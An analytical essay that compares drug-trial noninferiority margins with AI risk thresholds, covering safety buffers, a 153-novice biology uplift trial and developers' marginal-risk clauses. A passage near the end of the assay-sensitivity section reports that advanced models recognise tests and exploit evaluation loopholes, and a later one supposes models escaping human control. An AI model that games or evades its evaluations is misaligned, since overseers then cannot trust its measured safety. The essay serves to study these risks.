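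This safety margin is a buffer between a model's measured capability and the threshold. Widening it makes the requirement stricter, whereas widening the FDA's risk margin makes the requirement more lenient, because the risk margin is the increase in harm that a trial must rule out. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on some test. It must score below 40 with a 10-point buffer and below 30 with a 20-point buffer.

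In this example, the threshold of 50 is equivalent to the risk margin because it marks the limit of what is acceptable. The buffer is closer to the discount that a company applies to a control drug's past effect when it doubts that the effect still holds, since both allow for errors and changes that the data cannot show.

A developer also has to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Suppose the model scores 35, with a confidence interval from 28 to 42. If the 10-point buffer already allows for measurement error, the developer can compare 35 with the reduced limit of 40, and the model passes. If the buffer covers only improvements after the test, the developer should compare the upper bound of 42 instead, and the model fails. Since the Code's margin must cover both measurement error and later improvements, a developer who reports only "a margin of 10 points" has not given enough information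 to check the decision.

### A buffer with a number

Before the EU acted, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, measured in effective computing power. The idea was that a model could grow sixfold before it became dangerous.

Such a buffer has to be large enough to last until the next test. If Anthropic tests its models each time effective computing power has grown fourfold, growth between tests uses up a factor of 4 in a sixfold buffer, which leaves a factor of 1.5 (6/4) for errors in the tests. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's illustration, the buffer would last about ten months, or about five if the pace of progress doubled.

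Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024. It had found that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and it admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied instead on observations and rough forecasts. It thought this posed little risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numeric predictions later.

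The number was hard to translate into a test result. A developer can measure a sixfold increase in computing power, but using it as a buffer requires predicting how much more dangerous the larger model would be. Without evidence from larger models, nobody can tell whether a model that scores 35 on a test with a threshold of 50 would score 40 or 60 with six times the computing power. Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect performance on the same tests.

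## Can the reasoning behind drug margins support an AI threshold?

Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it could not connect the number to its test results, and researchers disagree about whether numeric limits on AI risk would work any better. In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared limiting a model's capabilities with limiting the risk itself, for example by capping any increase in the chance of a catastrophic attack. They thought a limit on risk was more principled but harder to check reliably, so they recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

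AI companies have mostly not quantified how much risk they consider acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which stand in for the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 0% for stating its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. OpenAI describes severe harm with rough numbers, such as thousands of deaths or injuries, but doesn't attach a probability to any specific risk.

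### Arguments for and against a number

The main argument for numeric limits is that other people can check them. Developers' policies on biological weapons often refer to "meaningful uplift". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says this phrase identifies a real concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two companies could get the same result from the same test and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful. Developers' frameworks already differ in their thresholds, their buffers and how often they require tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

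A company that releases a model accepts some increase in risk, whether or not it says how much. Naming a figure also lets outsiders calculate what that figure permits, as they can with the FDA's 1.8, and argue that it is too high.

Opponents can reply that nobody can check a number against experience when the harm has never happened. Suppose a company promises to keep the yearly chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe below 1 in 1,000. At that risk, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99%. If the real risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the company had kept its promise. By contrast, a company testing a diabetes drug could check it against the FDA's limit of 1.8 with 122 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

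Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) also explain that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, is more critical of developers. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that developers' safety frameworks fall short of the risk assessments expected in mature fields, where the worst possible accident is far less severe than human extinction. A precise limit could make this problem worse by presenting a guess as a measurement.

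This objection is convincing against a threshold stated as a probability of catastrophe, but weaker against a limit on uplift, because researchers can repeatedly measure how much an AI system helps people with a task. The difficult part is connecting those measurements with harm.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Every virus and cell in the trial was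 safe enough for an ordinary teaching or research laboratory.

The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model after the trial, pooling the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

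The table compares four of their results with two possible limits. The interval for cell growth is an approximation from the published success rates, and they reported the other three intervals.

| Outcome | Success with AI relative to internet alone (95% interval) | Excludes 3? | Excludes 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, simple comparison | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | Yes | No |
| Core sequence, Bayesian model | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) | Yes | No |
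| Typical task, Bayesian model | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) | Yes | No |
| Growing cells | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) | Yes | Yes |

The AI models pass on every outcome with a limit of 3, but fail on the first three with a limit of 2. Hong and colleagues set no limit because they designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI, not to rule one out. Anyone who chooses a limit now already knows whether 2.62 exceeds it. The models would pass with Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8, but Anthropic chose that cut-off for written plans, not laboratory work.

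The result for growing cells is less reassuring than it looks. In the internet group, 55.3% of people succeeded, so the ratio would have been 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. If a regulator looked only at the estimated ratio, any AI system would pass a limit of 2 on that task.

A limit of 3 can also be tested with far fewer people. If 6.6% of people complete the core sequence and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 250 people per group for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of 3. Excluding a ratio of 2 takes about 620 per group, or eight times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited. The smaller sample is a practical reason to prefer 3, but, as with the FDA's 1.8, it doesn't show that a threefold increase is acceptable.

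### How much harm does a ratio allow?

A twofold increase in a tiny risk may matter little, while a 10% increase in a large one could be disastrous. Suppose novices make 20 serious attempts a year to cause an epidemic, and each success would kill 100,000 people. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI and R is the ratio by which AI multiplies that chance, the expected number of extra deaths a year is

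20 × p × 100,000 × (R − 1)

Expected deaths are a long-run average, so 20 a year could mean one attack every 5,000 years that kills 100,000 people. The last column below shows the ratio that would add 20 expected deaths a year.

| Chance of success without AI | Expected deaths a year without AI | Extra deaths if AI doubles the chance | Ratio that adds 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
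| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 1.1 |

Someone who accepts the same number of deaths could therefore defend a limit of 11, 2 or 1.1, depending on a baseline that nobody knows. The 6.6% in Hong and colleagues' internet group can't be used as that baseline, because the study gave participants a laboratory and supplies that a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants also completed separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project.

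A ratio of success rates also leaves out any effect on how many people try. In the trial, people with AI were more likely to begin the tasks. If AI raised the number of attempts by half and multiplied the success rate by 1.42, there would be about 2.1 times as many successes.

The ratio for a single task may not apply to a series of tasks either. If an attack required three independent tasks and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, so this calculation may exaggerate the effect. But it shows why a regulator has to specify whether a limit applies to one task or to the whole sequence.

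### No equivalent of M1

An efficacy margin cannot exceed M1, but an AI limit has no such ceiling. We have no record of attacks with and without AI from which to calculate one, and even a good record would show only how much AI had increased the risk. People would still have to decide how large an increase to accept, as they do when setting a risk margin for a drug.

An AI threshold could be based on the risk from existing technology. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport rule that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art, meaning no more dangerous. Applied strictly to uplift, this rule would set a limit of 1, which any tool that helps beginners learn biology might exceed. A looser version would allow AI to add as much risk as the internet did. But nobody decided how much biological risk to accept from the internet before it spread,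 so the comparison would make the limit familiar but wouldn't justify it.

Expert judgement is another candidate, and the trial gives some evidence about its accuracy. Hong and colleagues report that specialists and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters were predicting the results of a particular experiment, which is a much clearer question than how often terrorists would succeed. They still predicted almost twice the actual success rate without AI and expected AI to more than double the rate, so estimates for real attacks should have very wide ranges.

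The reasoning behind M2, the largest acceptable loss, applies better to AI. Somebody has to judge how much extra risk a model's benefits justify, just as doctors judge how much loss of efficacy is acceptable for patients. However, a patient who takes a drug usually gets both its benefits and its harms. Most victims of an epidemic would have had no say in whether a company released the model that helped cause it, so the preferences of the model's users are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable.

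### How long a result stays true

The constancy assumption in drug trials concerns an old drug whose effect may have faded, whereas an AI treatment itself keeps changing. The AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, before the trial ended, so the treatment changed even within eight weeks.

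Later models have made its results harder to apply. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed the CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate is not the worst case, partly because developers are adding specialised biology tools and users are becoming more skilled. An increase of about 15% would bring the upper bound from 2.62 to 3, which would take less than five months if uplift grew by 20% every six months.

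A drug company might reduce M1 by a fifth to allow for doubts about constancy. For AI, a fixed discount could be out of date within a year, so repeating the test is a better remedy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download and modify, recommends that developers retest the affected parts after a material change. These changes include new training data or methods, a different model architecture, new tools and a different form of release. Retesting at these points would catch most changes by the developer, but not a rise in users' skill.

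The comparison group changes too. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in the internet group, including the AI-written summaries that search engines now show above their results. That was right if the question was how much AI helps compared with no AI. But an ordinary person with "just the internet" now has those summaries. If the comparison group could use them, it would probably do better and the ratio would fall, even though the models would be just as dangerous.

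Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the technology of 2023, 10% with an AI model already on the market and 11% with a new one. The success rate with the new model is 2.2 times the rate with the older technology, but only 1.1 times the rate with the existing model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and finds that they don't consistently specify which kind of comparison they use.

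### Could the test have detected the danger?

Assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists, applies almost unchanged to AI testing. An AI system can look harmless in a test because it is harmless or because the test failed to bring out what it can do.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. Using the internet group's actual results, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety would therefore be a mistake, one that noninferiority trials are designed to prevent.

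Comparing the upper bound with a limit avoids that mistake, since a small trial produces a wide interval. But if participants used the AI badly, a larger trial would only give a narrow interval around an uplift lower than skilled users would get. In this trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so lack of effort alone probably doesn't explain the result. Real novices may have the same difficulties, although a determined attacker could spend far longer learning to overcome them.

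Results on computer-based tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so this result would fail a limit of 2 or 3 on the odds ratio. The exception was a set of long virology tasks, on which the AI group scored 0.534 and the control group 0.582. A regulator could therefore decide the verdict by choosing the test. The contrast does not prove that the laboratory trial was insensitive, because answering questions and handling cells require different skills.

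For drug trials that look for harm, the ICH recommends including a group on a treatment known to cause that harm. The equivalent here would be a third group of novices with help from an experienced biologist. If those novices did no better than the internet group, the trial could not detect even the benefit of expert help. Hong and colleagues had no such group, but two of their results suggest that their trial could detect some effects. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

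Developers could check automated tests in a similar way. One team could teach a model a harmless skill and train the model to hide it, and a second team could try to find the skill. If the second team failed, its failure to find a dangerous skill in a new model would be weak evidence that the model lacks one.

AI models can undermine their own evaluations, a problem that drug trials do not have and that no such check would fully solve. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. MIRI points out that in mature fields the system under assessment cannot subvert the assessment. If a new model is better than its predecessors at recognising tests, an evaluation method that worked on the earlier models may fail on the new one.

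### When each model is compared with the last

Biocreep, the gradual loss of efficacy over successive noninferior drugs, has a close counterpart in AI policies that measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. That baseline can include models that other companies have already released.

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table quotes five of the policies they examined.

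| Developer | Policy date | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model" |
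| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift over existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this, then announce its own adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework containing this clause "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

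Anthropic was the sixth company. Its policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic explains that it used to commit to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

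There is a good argument for comparing a model with its rivals. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, restricting another one may inconvenience honest users and protect almost nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accordingly describes safety frameworks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as especially valuable when a model adds risk beyond that of existing tools.

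But Williams and colleagues doubt that the conditions for this argument usually hold. Attackers would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, a second unsafe model can add victims simply because more people would be using an unsafe model. If each of two models had a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both would roughly double the risk.

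Even when each comparison is accurate, small increases can add up. Suppose a rule allows each new model to raise attackers' chance of success by up to 20% over the best model already available. If each model raises it by 15%, they all pass, but the chance doubles after five models and triples after eight. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and note that the Frontier Model Forum has also warned of "risk creep".

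*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a company can make each increase smaller by releasing models in smaller steps. More developers also mean more increases, so if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post suggests that a limit could apply to the rate of increase instead of to each model, though its author had not seen anyone propose this.

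There is more reason to worry about this danger than about biocreep in drugs. New drugs have been about as good as their controls on average, so losses in one generation can be offset by gains in the next. AI developers, however, try to make every model more capable than the last, so risk tends to rise with each model unless safeguards improve as quickly.

The remedy for drugs, comparing each new one with the original control, should work for AI too. Anthropic does something similar in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It considers whether a model could replace specialists that a team would otherwise need, where "otherwise" could mean, for example, having only "the best AI models as of 2023". This baseline stays fixed even if a competitor releases a dangerous model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months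 that assess both overall and marginal risk. Readers can therefore check whether overall risk is rising even when each increase seems small.

### What a defensible limit would require

To justify a limit of 3 on uplift for novices, a regulator would have to start with the harm it would accept. If it accepted at most 20 extra expected deaths a year, and the highest plausible estimate without AI was 10 a year, the limit would be 1 + 20/10 = 3. Using the highest estimate follows the cautious logic of M1. The regulator would also have to explain why the model's benefits justified 20 extra expected deaths a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought that regulators should ultimately set such limits, and a company that profits from releasing the model is in a poor position to do so.

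The limit for a trial would then have to be stricter than 3, to allow for what the trial could not measure. If uplift might grow by 30% before the next test, the limit would fall to 3/1.3, or 2.3. If AI might also increase the number of attempts by 20%, it would fall further, to 1.9. The 2.62 from Hong and colleagues' trial would exceed both of these limits, although it is below 3. The regulator should publish each allowance separately so that others can check whether it has missed one or counted the same uncertainty twice.

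Before the trial, the regulator would also need to specify the tasks, the comparison group and the tools that group could use. It would have to require that the upper bound, not just the estimate, fall below the limit. The trial would need a group given help known to be effective, and the result would expire after a set time or a material change to the model. To prevent creep, the limit of 3 would have to cover the total increase since a fixed date, including any increase caused by other companies' models.

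The baseline is the weakest part of this justification. If the highest plausible estimate were 200 deaths a year instead of 10, the limit would be 1.1. At the success rate in Hong and colleagues' internet group, a trial would need about 33,000 people per group to test that limit, even if AI made no difference.

A limit based on such uncertain figures can still be useful, because an AI model that fails it can often be released with more safeguards, as Claude Opus 4 was, while a drug that fails its trial may never reach patients. If those safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, a regulator can justify requiring them on weak evidence. The regulator would need much stronger evidence to justify using the same number as proof that a model is safe without them.
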